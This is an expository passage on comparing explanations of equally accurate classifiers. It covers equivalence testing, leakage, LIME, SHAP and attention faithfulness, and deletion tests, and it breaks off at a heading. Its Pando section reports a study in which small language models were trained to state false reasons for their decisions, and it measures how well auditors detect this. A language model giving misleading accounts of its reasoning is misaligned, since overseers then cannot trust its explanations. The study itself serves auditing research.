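| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8400 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8410 |
| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8401 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8373 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8411 |

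### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

With 37 features, the glass-box model scored 0.8430 and the best alternative 0.8440. A p-value above 0.05 from an ordinary significance test would not show that the models perform equally well, because the p-value is calculated by assuming that they do and measures only how surprising the data would be if that were true. Many researchers would still report equal performance on that basis. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of them based on a non-significant result. According to Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, about half of scientific papers make this mistake.

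A non-significant difference in accuracy can be badly misleading when the test set is small. Suppose researchers test two models on 73 patients, half of them ill, and both have an AUROC of about 0.80. The standard error of each AUROC is then about 0.05. If the models' errors are moderately correlated, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.05, so even a gap of 0.10 would not be statistically significant.

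Large studies have the opposite problem, because they can make a trivial gap statistically significant. In simulations for *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), two classifiers differed in accuracy by half a percentage point. With 50 datasets, a standard test found a significant difference about a quarter of the time.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence

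A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Let $d$ be the AUROC of the glass-box model minus that of a competitor, and let $\delta$ be the smallest loss that would matter. The test assumes that the glass-box model is worse by at least $\delta$ and drops that assumption only if the data contradict it:

$$H_0: d \le -\delta, \qquad \text{reject if } \frac{\hat d + \delta}{SE} > 1.645,$$

where $\hat d$ is the measured difference, $SE$ is its standard error, and 1.645 is the cut-off for a 5% error rate. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this test for a model that has some other advantage, such as being easier to interpret, and only has to be good enough.

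A clear lead for the glass-box model would distort a comparison of explanations as much as a deficit would, so an equivalence test adds a second one-sided test, which rejects $d \ge \delta$ if $(\hat d - \delta)/SE < -1.645$. The models count as equivalent only if both tests reject, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for $d$ lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. Some guides are stricter, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls for a 95% interval.

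Bin Tareaf and colleagues set the margin $\delta$ at 0.005. In the comparison with TabPFN, the glass-box model was ahead by 0.0042, with a 90% interval from 0.0031 to 0.0053, which implies a standard error of about 0.00067. For non-inferiority, the test statistic is (0.0042 + 0.005)/0.00067 = 13.7, far above the cut-off. For the test of whether the lead is smaller than the margin, it is (0.0042 − 0.005)/0.00067 = −1.2, which does not reach −1.645. The glass-box model is clearly no worse than TabPFN, but it may be better by more than the margin, so the tests do not establish that the two are equivalent.

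TabICL had the highest score, 0.0010 above the glass-box model. If its standard error was about the same as TabPFN's, the two test values are 6.0 and −9.0, and both tests reject easily. The glass-box model was non-inferior to all nine competitors on every set of features, and with 37 features it was equivalent to all of them except TabPFN. These results account for the increased chance of a false positive across nine comparisons.

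The standard errors are small partly because the test set contained 88,413 people and partly because both models were tested on the same people. Someone who is hard to classify lowers both models' scores, so the difference between the scores depends much less on who happened to be in the test set.

The weak point is the margin, an AUROC difference of 0.005. Given 1,000 pairs of one person with a past heart attack and one without, a model whose AUROC is higher by that amount will put about five more pairs in the right order. Bin Tareaf and colleagues justify the margin by saying that a difference this small is unlikely to matter, that it is a tenth of the effect of leakage (discussed below), and that it is about as large as the variation between runs. In drug trials, the European Medicines Agency expects a margin to have both a clinical and a statistical justification. Here the clinical justification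 is only asserted, and an estimate of how many more heart attacks a screening programme would miss would have been more convincing. Variation between runs is a poor basis for a margin because a noisier experiment would justify a wider one.

The margin is also generous for this dataset. All ten scores lie within 0.0045 of each other, and even plain logistic regression might have passed. One way to avoid arguing over the margin is to report the tightest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of language models. Readers with a stricter standard could then judge for themselves. For TabICL, the tightest margin would be about 0.002, under the same assumption about the standard error.

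Another limitation is that the formal tests used only one of five random splits of the data. Averaged over all five, the lead over TabPFN was 0.0035. An interval of the same width around that figure would have ended at 0.0046, and TabPFN would have been equivalent as well. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains that a larger test set reduces the noise from the choice of test cases, but only more training runs reduce the noise from training itself. The tests in the heart-attack study account for the first kind of noise. Bin Tareaf and colleagues report the variation over five runs but don't test it, because five runs are too few. Their results show that particular trained models match, which is enough for comparing those models' explanations but is weaker evidence that the methods match in general.

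### What else has to match

Models can reach equal AUROC even when they have been tuned unequally. Bin Tareaf and colleagues gave most models 15 to 30 tuning trials each and left the two foundation models untuned, because those are meant to work without tuning. By the formula for random search in the previous section, 15 trials give only a 54% chance of finding a setting in the best 5%, and 30 trials give 79%. Their search method was more sophisticated than random search, so these figures are a rough guide. More tuning would probably have helped the glass-box model little. When Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned explainable boosting machines on three datasets, the AUROC changed by less than 0.002 each time. The ordinary neural network may have benefited more from extra tuning.

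Models with the same AUROC can also assign very different risks, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20% have had a heart attack. Most of the classifiers were trained with class weights, which made each heart attack count for more and inflated the predicted probabilities. These probabilities were off by 23 to 29 percentage points on average, compared with one point for the foundation models, which used no weights. An explanation of why someone has a 30% risk is misleading if the true figure for such people is 3%, even if the factors in it are right.

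Researchers can fix this by converting each score into the rate observed among people with similar scores. That worked for every model, but it adds a step that the glass-box model's curves do not show. Training without class weights avoids that step and brought the glass-box model's error down to 0.3 points.

The two models' errors can also fall on different people. At a threshold chosen to catch about 85% of past heart attacks, the glass-box model caught 89.0% of men's but only 75.4% of women's. XGBoost had almost the same gap between the sexes. The gap in detection between racial and ethnic groups was 24 percentage points for the glass-box model and 18 for XGBoost, though both figures come from a single run, so chance may account for some of the difference. Still, if a study of explanations drew its cases mainly from a group with low detection, participants would see more mistakes from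 one model than from the other.

The glass-box model's readable structure helped show where the gap between men and women came from. Deleting every term that involved sex left a gap of 4.3 points, because other answers carry information about sex. But separate thresholds for men and women cut the gap to about one point in both models, so the fix did not require a glass-box model.

Finally, models that are equally accurate should remain so on later data. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their trained models unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey. Each model's score fell by between 0.0009 and 0.0016, so the scores stayed close together. The comparison of EXPLAIN with neural networks still lacks this check, although one year of a stable health survey is an easier test than several years of malware.

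### Models that match because they share a flaw

Studies of this survey commonly report an AUROC of about 0.89, and all ten classifiers reached that level with all 39 features. Two of the features were a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan. Many people receive such a diagnosis or scan because they have had a heart attack. This is target leakage, in which a feature contains information that exists only because of the outcome. Unlike a shortcut, such as those in the domain-name data, a leaked feature has a real connection with the outcome, but it would not be available, or would not mean the same thing, when a doctor screens someone whose condition is still unknown.

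When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed the two features, every model lost between 0.049 and 0.051, about fifty times the gap between the glass-box model and TabICL. Before the removal, the glass-box model had been equivalent to all nine competitors. Models can therefore pass an equivalence test even when they all rely on the same leak. Faithful explanations of these models would rank angina near the top, and doctors might find them convincing because angina is so obviously linked to heart attacks.

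Removing any strong predictor lowers accuracy, so a large drop does not by itself prove leakage. The argument for leakage depends on what people know about the order of events, which is uncertain for angina. Angina can precede a heart attack, in which case it is a legitimate warning sign, but a survey that records all past diagnoses at once cannot establish which came first. The study therefore tests several sets of features. Also removing earlier strokes lowered the scores by about another 0.008. With only 15 answers that need no medical contact, such as age, weight and smoking, the scores fell to about 0.82. The models stayed close together throughout, so the conclusion that they match does not depend on which of these feature sets is used.

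### Using a glass-box model to test explanation methods

Tests of faithfulness usually lack an independent record of how the model works, but a glass-box model provides one. Bin Tareaf and colleagues ranked the features by their exact importance in the explainable boosting machine and checked how closely post-hoc methods reproduced that ranking.

They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation (τ), which is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. A τ of 0.87 means that 93.5% of the pairs are in the same order.

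| Explanation method | Model explained | Agreement with the glass-box ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP (SHAP for decision trees) | XGBoost | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP (SHAP for any model) | The glass-box model itself | 0.87 |
| LIME | The glass-box model itself | 0.63 |

The TreeSHAP figure is the highest, but it compares an explanation of XGBoost with the true importances in the glass-box model, so it doesn't measure TreeSHAP's error. The two models' predictions correlate at about 0.99, but the features may still have a different order of importance in XGBoost. If they do, even a perfect explanation of XGBoost would score below 1. The study cannot separate this difference between the models from any error in TreeSHAP's explanation.

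KernelSHAP and LIME explain the same model that supplies the true ranking, so differences between models cannot affect their results. LIME did poorly. Its agreement with the true ranking stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it used, which means it put almost one in five pairs of features in the wrong order. Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that it misidentified roughly half of the ten most important features, but their overlap score of 0.45 corresponds to about six correct features out of ten, because the score divides the number of features on both top-ten lists by the number on either.

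KernelSHAP improved from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500. Some of the remaining gap may be due to sample size, and some may not be error, because SHAP and the glass-box model can define importance differently. The explainable boosting machine has separate terms for pairs of features, whereas a Shapley value divides a pair's effect between the two features. Even exact Shapley values could therefore rank features somewhat differently.

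The test also covers only the overall ranking. A patient would want an explanation of one prediction, and errors in single explanations can cancel out in an average. A sum of curves should also be an easy case for methods that produce a sum of scores. LIME's failure on it is a reason to doubt LIME on more complicated models, but KernelSHAP's better result does not show that it would do as well on a neural network.

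### How often a match exists

One widely shared figure suggests that more explainable models often match the accuracy of less explainable ones. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a study of nearly 100 tabular datasets by researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp. It reports that for almost 70% of the datasets, a more explainable model involved no loss of accuracy. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) also gives a figure of 70%.

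In the study's own results, the best black box had a higher F1 than the best simple model on 68.9% of the 90 datasets. This figure is close to the articles' 70%, but it supports the opposite conclusion. Most of the gaps were small, so the articles may have treated small losses as no loss. But the researchers set no margin for what counts as a match, so 70% is not a tested rate of matched accuracy.

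The count also depends on how the researchers set up the comparison. They limited simple models to seven elements, such as rules or coefficients, which excludes an explainable boosting machine with dozens of curves. They also chose the best simple model and the best black box by test score. The black-box group had more chances to get a high score by luck because it had more models, including very large trees, rule lists and linear models as well as forests, networks and support vector machines.

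Looser limits on model size make equal accuracy easier to reach. On the 40 datasets in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), explainable boosting machines had a mean AUROC of 0.9188, compared with 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost. But these averages can hide differences on single datasets, and 16 of the 40 were synthetic. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared seven interpretable classifiers on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking, and its measures of dataset complexity did not reliably predict which classifier would do best. Anyone who needs equal accuracy therefore has to test for it on the dataset in question.

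All of this concerns tables, where the features already exist. The contrast between feature-based and deep learning classifiers matters most for raw inputs such as images, where the evidence favours deep learning. Demircioğlu (2023), in *Are deep models in radiomics performing better than generic models?*, reviewed 69 studies that applied both to medical scans. In the feature-based approach, someone outlines a tumour on the scan, and software computes features of the outlined region by fixed formulas. Deep networks did better in 49 of 66 comparisons on data from the same hospitals and worse in 13, with a median advantage of 0.045 in AUROC. On data from other hospitals, they did better in 13 of 20, and the median advantage fell to 0.025.

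These figures probably overstate deep learning's advantage. In many of the papers, researchers set out to show that deep learning is better, and Demircioğlu suspects that they put more work into the network. Some tried only one method of choosing features. Researchers may also not have published studies in which the network was less accurate. The median test set had 73 patients if it came from the same hospital and 94 if it came from elsewhere, so most single results are too uncertain to establish whether the two approaches differ in accuracy. Even where feature-based models are more accurate, their features may explain little. Demircioğlu gives "Wavelet-HLH_glrlm_RunVariance" as an example of an obscure feature.

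A feature-based classifier can also be more accurate than a network trained on raw data. *Benchmarking Approaches* (Bickmann, Plagwitz and Varghese, 2024) compared two classifiers that sorted electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, into normal and four kinds of abnormality. XGBoost received measurements from a specialised analysis program, and the neural network InceptionTime received the raw signal. On the same records, XGBoost correctly identified an average of 70.9% of each class and InceptionTime 64.4%. Training InceptionTime on more than twice as many records raised its average only to 66.4%, though this was measured on a larger test set.

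Bickmann and colleagues tuned the feature-based classifier more extensively than the network. They searched 864 settings for XGBoost but only 18 for the network, which they trained for at most 20 passes through the data. The network's performance also varied by over 6% between runs on the same training data, which is about the size of the gap between the two classifiers. Reporting its best run should have favored the network, but a longer search might have found better settings.

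The features were available for only 46% of the records, so a hospital that relied on the feature-based classifier would need another method for the rest. Bickmann and colleagues suggest that the program may have failed to find the necessary landmarks in abnormal heartbeats, but features were missing about as often for normal recordings as for abnormal ones, which gives this explanation little support. XGBoost adds up many trees, so Bickmann and colleagues had to explain it with SHAP. Their study shows that a feature-based classifier can be more accurate than a deep learning one, but it doesn't show this for a glass-box model.

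### Comparing explanations when no match exists

If one kind of classifier cannot match the other's accuracy, researchers can build several versions of each, from small and readable to large and accurate, instead of comparing a single pair. They can then plot each version's accuracy against its explainability. Where the two curves cover the same levels of accuracy, the plot shows which kind is easier to explain at each level. Where only one kind reaches a level, the plot shows how much accuracy people would have to give up for a better explanation. EXPLAIN's 28-feature and 76-feature versions already provide two points on such a curve.

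A different training method may close smaller gaps. The INSEAD and Antwerp researchers also trained simple models to imitate the best black box instead of learning from the original labels. This raised the simple models' scores slightly on average, and the gain came from the datasets on which black boxes had been ahead. The researchers suggest that the black box may filter out some of the noise in the labels.

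The difficult part of the plot is choosing a scale for explainability. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* plots accuracy against a measure of complexity for six types of model. Within one type, a count can work well. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that for linear models, interpretability often means having few coefficients. But no count puts 20 rules, 40 curves and a heat map on one scale, so *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* gave up comparing interpretability across types of model.

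Simulatability, the share of a model's outputs that participants predict correctly from its explanations, could provide a common scale for comparing the versions. Measuring it would take many participants, because every point on the curve needs its own group. It also favours accurate models, because people can often guess their outputs by working out the right answer themselves. Each version would therefore need a second group who see the same cases without explanations, and the curve would plot the difference between the two groups' scores.

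## Review texts: comparing which words four models rely on

Explanations of equally accurate classifiers can be hard to compare, such as a list of features for EXPLAIN and a character heatmap for M-ResNet. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, avoided this problem by explaining both kinds of classifier in the same units, the words of a text. They then measured how much the models' most important words overlapped.

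### Four models and three ways to explain each

Two of the three tasks were to tell positive from negative opinions, in Yelp reviews and in single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The third was to tell genuine TripAdvisor reviews from fake ones written by paid crowdworkers.

The two feature-based models were a linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives each word a coefficient and adds up the coefficients, and XGBoost. Both used individual words as features. The two deep learning models were an LSTM, which processes the words in order and carries information forward from earlier ones, and BERT, which relates all the words to each other and was pretrained on a large body of text. Both deep learning models use attention, a set of weights for averaging the network's internal representations of the words.

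Lai and colleagues explained each model with LIME, with SHAP and with a built-in method.

| Model | Built-in importance of a word | Accuracy on Yelp | SST | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Size of its coefficient | 92.3% | 80.8% | 86.3% |
| XGBoost | How much it helped to reduce the training error | 88.8% | 75.9% | 83.4% |
| LSTM | Its attention weight | 93.9% | 82.6% | 88.4% |
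| BERT | Its attention weight in the last layer | 95.5% | 92.2% | 90.9% |

These built-in scores measure different things. The SVM's coefficients are part of its decision rule, but a word's exact contribution is its coefficient times its value in the review. XGBoost's scores summarise the whole training process, so "fresh" gets the same score in every review that contains it. Attention weights vary between reviews, but they are only one step in a long calculation.

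### The overlap on one restaurant review

To compare two lists of important words, Lai and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two lists of ten words that share $s$ words have a similarity of $s/(20-s)$, so lists that share five words score only 0.33.

The paper prints the top ten words for a review of a burrito restaurant. These are the lists for the SVM and BERT:

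| Model | Built-in | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | always, can, even, favorite, fresh, park, prepared, quick, sauce, seating | always, and, be, dinner, even, favorite, fresh, quick, the, you |
| BERT | dinner, enough, i, ingredients, me, places, quick, relatively, typically, the full stop | and, cause, enough, favorite, fresh, hot, limited, one, to, watch |

The built-in lists share only "quick", so their similarity is 1/19, or about 0.05. The LIME lists share "and", "favorite" and "fresh", which gives 3/17, or about 0.18. The same calculation for every pair of models gives:

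| Pair | Built-in | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| SVM and XGBoost | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| SVM and LSTM | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| SVM and BERT | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost and LSTM | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| XGBoost and BERT | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| LSTM and BERT | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A single review is weak evidence, because two lists of ten words drawn at random from its roughly 55 different words would share three or more about a quarter of the time. But the pattern in this table, with LIME raising five of the six similarities, also appeared in the averages over the test sets.

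### What held across the three tasks

The SVM's important words were more similar to XGBoost's than to the deep learning models', whichever explanation method Lai and colleagues used. Post-hoc methods, especially LIME, tended to make different models look more alike than the built-in methods did. Lai and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME uses only a model's predictions, not its internal workings.

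Several of their expectations were wrong. Similarity between models was not much higher for short lists of important words than for long ones, though they had expected models to agree on at least the top one or two. On SST, the built-in top words of XGBoost and the LSTM overlapped less than random lists would. LIME's words were also not reliably closer to SHAP's than to the built-in ones. The methods disagreed most about the deep learning models.

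The words two models relied on were not always more similar when the models predicted the same label. On the fake reviews, the important words for the SVM and the LSTM were less similar when the two models agreed on the label than when they disagreed. Two classifiers can therefore give a review the same label for different reasons, or at least with different explanations.

### Differences in skill and differences between training runs

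BERT was more accurate than the SVM by 3.2 percentage points on Yelp and by 11.4 on SST, where it made fewer than half as many errors. This gap may account for some of the difference between their important words. For example, a network that interprets "not bad" correctly should treat "bad" differently from a model that adds up weights for single words.

The LSTM's accuracy differed from the SVM's by 1.6 to 2.1 points across the tasks, whereas XGBoost trailed the SVM by 2.9 to 4.9 points. Yet the SVM relied on words more like XGBoost's than the LSTM's, which would not be expected if accuracy alone determined which words a model relies on. The kind of model therefore seems to matter, though this comparison cannot separate the effect of model kind from that of accuracy for BERT.

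*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) controlled for predictions more directly, by comparing models' SHAP explanations only on cases where all the models predicted the same class. It trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets and measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Kendall's. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

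In a further experiment, a neural network's explanations had a correlation of 0.51 with those of tree-based models and the same with those of linear models. But the explanations of two neural networks had a correlation of only 0.55 with each other. Thackshanaramana attributes this disagreement to random differences in training, which can produce networks with similar predictions but different attributions. Most of the apparent gap between neural networks and other models may therefore be variation that would also appear between two training runs of the same network.

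Lai and colleagues did not report such a comparison. A new study could train each model several times with different random starting points and measure how much its important words change. Only a difference between the SVM and BERT that exceeds this variation would be evidence about the two kinds of classifier.

### The same method for both, or the best method for each

Applying LIME to both the SVM and BERT removes one source of difference, but it replaces the SVM's exact explanation with an approximation. How much this costs is known for linear models. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what LIME returns for a linear model whose features are TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in the whole collection. With many samples, and if no single word dominates the text, the score of word $j$ is approximately

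$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the word's coefficient and $\phi_j$ its TF-IDF value. A word with coefficient 2.0 and value 0.3 gets about 0.82, and one with coefficient 1.0 and value 0.5 gets 0.68. Their exact contributions are 0.6 and 0.5. At its best, then, LIME gives a scaled copy of an explanation that anyone with access to the model already had.

A worse problem is that the sign of a word's LIME score can depend on the bandwidth, a setting that controls how quickly a copy's weight falls as more words are removed. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative score at one bandwidth and a positive score at another. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

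On the restaurant review, the SVM's LIME list shares only five of its ten words with the built-in list. This may be partly because the built-in list uses coefficients without the words' values, and partly because the SVM software returned only a class. Lai and colleagues gave LIME 0.999 for one class and 0.001 for the other, so LIME could detect the effect of a deletion only if it flipped the prediction. For a clearly positive review, most deletions would have appeared to have no effect.

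SHAP, the other shared method, also varied by model, with a program for linear models used on the SVM, one for trees on XGBoost and a gradient-based one on the two networks. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend that before interpreting a disagreement between two methods, researchers check that both explain the same output in the same units and with the same definition of a missing feature, and measure the approximation error of each. These checks are just as useful when one method explains two models. LIME would have failed the first check here, because it explained a yes-or-no answer for the SVM and a probability for the other models.

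A shared method can also hide real differences. In Thackshanaramana's study, agreement among tree-based models exceeded their agreement with the linear model by 0.26 under SHAP but by only 0.08 under LIME, although the LIME figure comes from five datasets. LIME fits a linear model around each case, so some of the extra similarity comes from the method itself. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) also found that attribution methods applied to BERT-type classifiers were biased towards certain positions and certain words or punctuation marks. On the restaurant review, "and" is on all four LIME lists but only one of the built-in lists. The word occurs three times, and LIME deletes all copies of a word at once, which may have inflated the word's score.

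A fair study therefore needs both comparisons. The first applies one method, with the same output and settings, to both models. The second uses the best available explanation of each model, such as exact contributions for the SVM and a well-tested attribution method for BERT. If the models differ in both comparisons, the choice of method is unlikely to be the cause. If they differ only in the second, either the difference comes from using two methods or the shared method misses a real difference between the models. Checking the SVM's LIME explanation against its exact one, as in the heart-attack study, can help decide which.

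### Finding common units

All four models took words as input, so common units were easy to find. Only BERT needed a conversion, because it splits some words into pieces. Lai and colleagues added up the attention on the pieces of each word. This step depends on the method, because Shapley values for the pieces need not add up to the value that the whole word would get as a single unit. Sarpong and Commey warn that scores for pieces, words and named variables are not directly comparable unless a study states how it converted one into another.

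Feature-based text classifiers often use measurements of the whole text instead. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (Mao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors of machine-written text that use features such as readability and lexical diversity, alongside networks that read the raw text. Researchers could put the two kinds of detector on a common scale in at least three ways.

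The first is to translate the features into words. A program deletes one word at a time, recomputes the features and records how the classifier's score changes. This works for any classifier, but it spreads the effect of a feature that describes the whole text across individual words. Suppose a review has 100 words, 60 of them different, so its lexical diversity is 0.60. The average is 0.70 and the feature's coefficient is 10, so low diversity lowers the score by 1.0 compared with an average review. Deleting a word that occurs once reduces the diversity to 59/99 and lowers the score by 0.04, while deleting one copy of a repeated word raises the score by 0.06. A reader would see a hundred faintly coloured words and could miss that the score is lower because the text repeats itself.

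Conversely, researchers can fit a simple model that predicts the network's output from the named features. This gives an explanation in terms people can discuss, but it leaves out whatever the network uses that the features don't capture. If the features account for 60% of the variation in the network's output, researchers should report that the other 40% is unexplained. The simple model may also attribute the output to readability when the network actually responds to particular words that are common in readable texts.

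The third option is a larger unit that suits both, such as the sentence. Removing a sentence can noticeably change both lexical diversity and a network's output. However, using whole sentences loses the detail within them, and a text with a sentence missing may be unlike anything in the training data. Since each translation favours one side or loses information, a study could show participants the explanations in their original form and use the common units only to measure overlap.

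### Whether attention explains anything

Similarity between two lists does not show which explanation is right. The lists can agree because both are wrong in the same way, or differ because the models rely on different words. "Park" and "seating" have some of the SVM's largest coefficients among the words in the restaurant review, even though they look like poor reasons to call it positive. BERT's built-in list is harder to defend because it consists of attention weights.

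In one of two tests of attention in LSTM-type networks, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ranked the words of each text by attention and by two other measures, the gradient and the change in output after removing the word. On SST, Kendall's correlation between attention and the gradient was about 0.4, which means that the two rankings put roughly 70% of word pairs in the same order. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation was 0.69. The LSTM's correlation is probably lower because its representation of each word also contains information about neighbouring words, so attention to a word is partly attention to its neighbours.

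Second, they kept the rest of the network fixed and looked for different attention weights that gave the same prediction. In a negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but other weights emphasised "was" and gave the same output, 0.01. It would therefore be misleading to tell a user that the prediction was due to "waste".

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first result but objected to the second. They argued that the network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing them by hand creates a model that no training process produced. They also argued that a good explanation need not be the only one. To test the LSTM's attention weights, they gave them to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On IMDb film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.888 when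 it learned its own and 0.863 when every word counted equally. The LSTM's attention evidently contains information about which words matter.

They also found that attention made little difference on SST, one of the three tasks that Lai and colleagues used. An LSTM with learned attention weights had an F1 of 0.831, compared with 0.822 for one that weighted every word equally. The attention weights are the LSTM's built-in explanation, so on that task the explanation describes a component that adds little to the model's performance.

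The two papers are compatible if attention marks words that are generally useful without showing what moved a particular prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone should explain predictions with attention rather than one of the many methods designed to score input words. That argument seems right for comparing classifiers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested, and Sarpong and Commey call attention "at best a partial" attribution. The similarity of 0.05 between the SVM and BERT is therefore weak evidence about what BERT relies on, and a new study should use a different method as its best explanation of the network.

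### Reasons that a language model states

Language models can now classify a review and explain the answer, an option Lai and colleagues did not have. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) asked a model to score the words behind its own sentiment predictions and found these scores about as faithful as LIME's. LIME's default settings required 5,000 queries for each sentence, while the model produced its explanation along with the prediction.

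A model can also explain its verdict on a review by rewriting the review so that the verdict changes. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), the rewritten reviews changed the verdict at least 94% of the time for the two larger of three models. Whether a rewrite works is easy to check by giving the model the new text. But turning "delicious" into "disgusting" would change the verdict of almost any competent classifier, so a changed verdict reveals little about this particular model.

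*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compared the words that four language models gave as their reasons with the words that people had marked. Agreement between the two measures only plausibility, and it depended heavily on text length and task difficulty.

### Pando: models with known rules

We can check most reliably whether a model's stated reason is faithful when we know its rule in advance. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to follow known rules. Each model read a description with ten named fields, such as the details of a car, and answered yes or no according to a decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false rule that used none of the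 same fields, and the rest learned to answer without giving a reason.

An automated investigator, built from other language models, was given ten of a model's decisions and predicted that model's decisions on new descriptions. In some conditions, it also received the model's stated reasons or the output of one interpretability method. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Extra information | Model trained to give true reasons | False reasons | No reasons |
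|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8 | 73.1 | 76.4 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.4 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 75.5 | 73.3 |

True reasons helped more than any interpretability method. When the reasons were false or absent, only the two gradient-based methods helped reliably. The other methods, including circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders (which split a network's activity into separate concepts), never added more than half a point over the ten decisions alone.

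Relevance patching helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. For models that had learned no reasons, it raised the investigator's F1 for naming the fields in the rule from 61.6% to 78.4%. The exact thresholds remained hard to recover from ten examples. Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the other methods failed. The scores from these methods depended little on whether a field was part of the rule, and some mainly reflected which field was being scored.

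An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether its stated reasons are true. In this experiment, relying on them gained 8.8 points if they were true and lost 1.9 if they were false, while relevance patching gained 3.7 to 6.4 points in every case. For models trained to give false reasons, a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples scored 78.5%, almost as well as relevance patching, because it was given the type of rule to look for. A comparison of explanations should include a control like this program, since some of what users learn may come from the examples they see.

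These were two-billion-parameter models with short rules, and success might not carry over to harder cases. The task also had named fields, so Zhong and colleagues could add up the gradient scores of all the words in each field. Ordinary reviews have no such fields, and a reviewer may express an opinion about the service in one word or over three sentences.

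## Domain names again: testing explanations by deleting characters

The overlap between two lists of important words cannot show which list is right. Zhong and colleagues could check explanations against known rules because they had trained those rules into their models. But nobody knows the rule inside M-ResNet, the neural network that slightly outperforms EXPLAIN at naming the malware family behind a domain name. Drichel and Meyer therefore tested explanations of its predictions indirectly, by deleting the characters that an explanation ranked highest and recording how quickly the prediction failed.

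Deletion tests are among the most common measures of faithfulness. They can help choose between explanations of the same network, although the choice may depend on how the characters are deleted. Using them to compare a network with a feature-based classifier is much harder.

### How the test works

Drichel and Meyer took their criteria from *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019), which compared six explanation methods on four neural networks that detect malware or find vulnerabilities in source code.

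Suppose M-ResNet gives mwkwhvkdpp.info a score of 0.95 for the Conficker family. An explanation method ranks the 15 characters by how strongly they supported this prediction. A program deletes the top character, and M-ResNet scores the altered name for Conficker again. The program does the same with the top two characters, the top three and so on, up to ten. The score after $k$ deletions is

$$DA_k(x, f) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_y,$$

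where $f$ is the network, $x$ is the name, $x_1$ to $x_k$ are its $k$ highest-ranked characters and $y$ is the family that the network originally predicted. The area under the curve of these scores sums up the result. If the scores after one to four deletions are 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, their average is 0.26. A worse ranking might give 0.90, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.35, which average 0.65. Lower is better, because deleting the characters that matter should make the prediction fail quickly.

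In the tests by Warnecke and colleagues, methods that use the network's internal weights did best. Integrated gradients averaged 0.431 over the four networks (lower is better), compared with 0.582 for LIME and 0.823 for SHAP, run in a version that only queries the network. LEMNA, a security method Drichel's group had suggested in 2021 for a comparison with EXPLAIN, scored 0.702. A study that used integrated gradients for the network and LIME for EXPLAIN's forest could therefore put the forest at a disadvantage. TreeSHAP would be a fairer counterpart because it uses the trees' structure.

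### Two ways of deleting and two rankings

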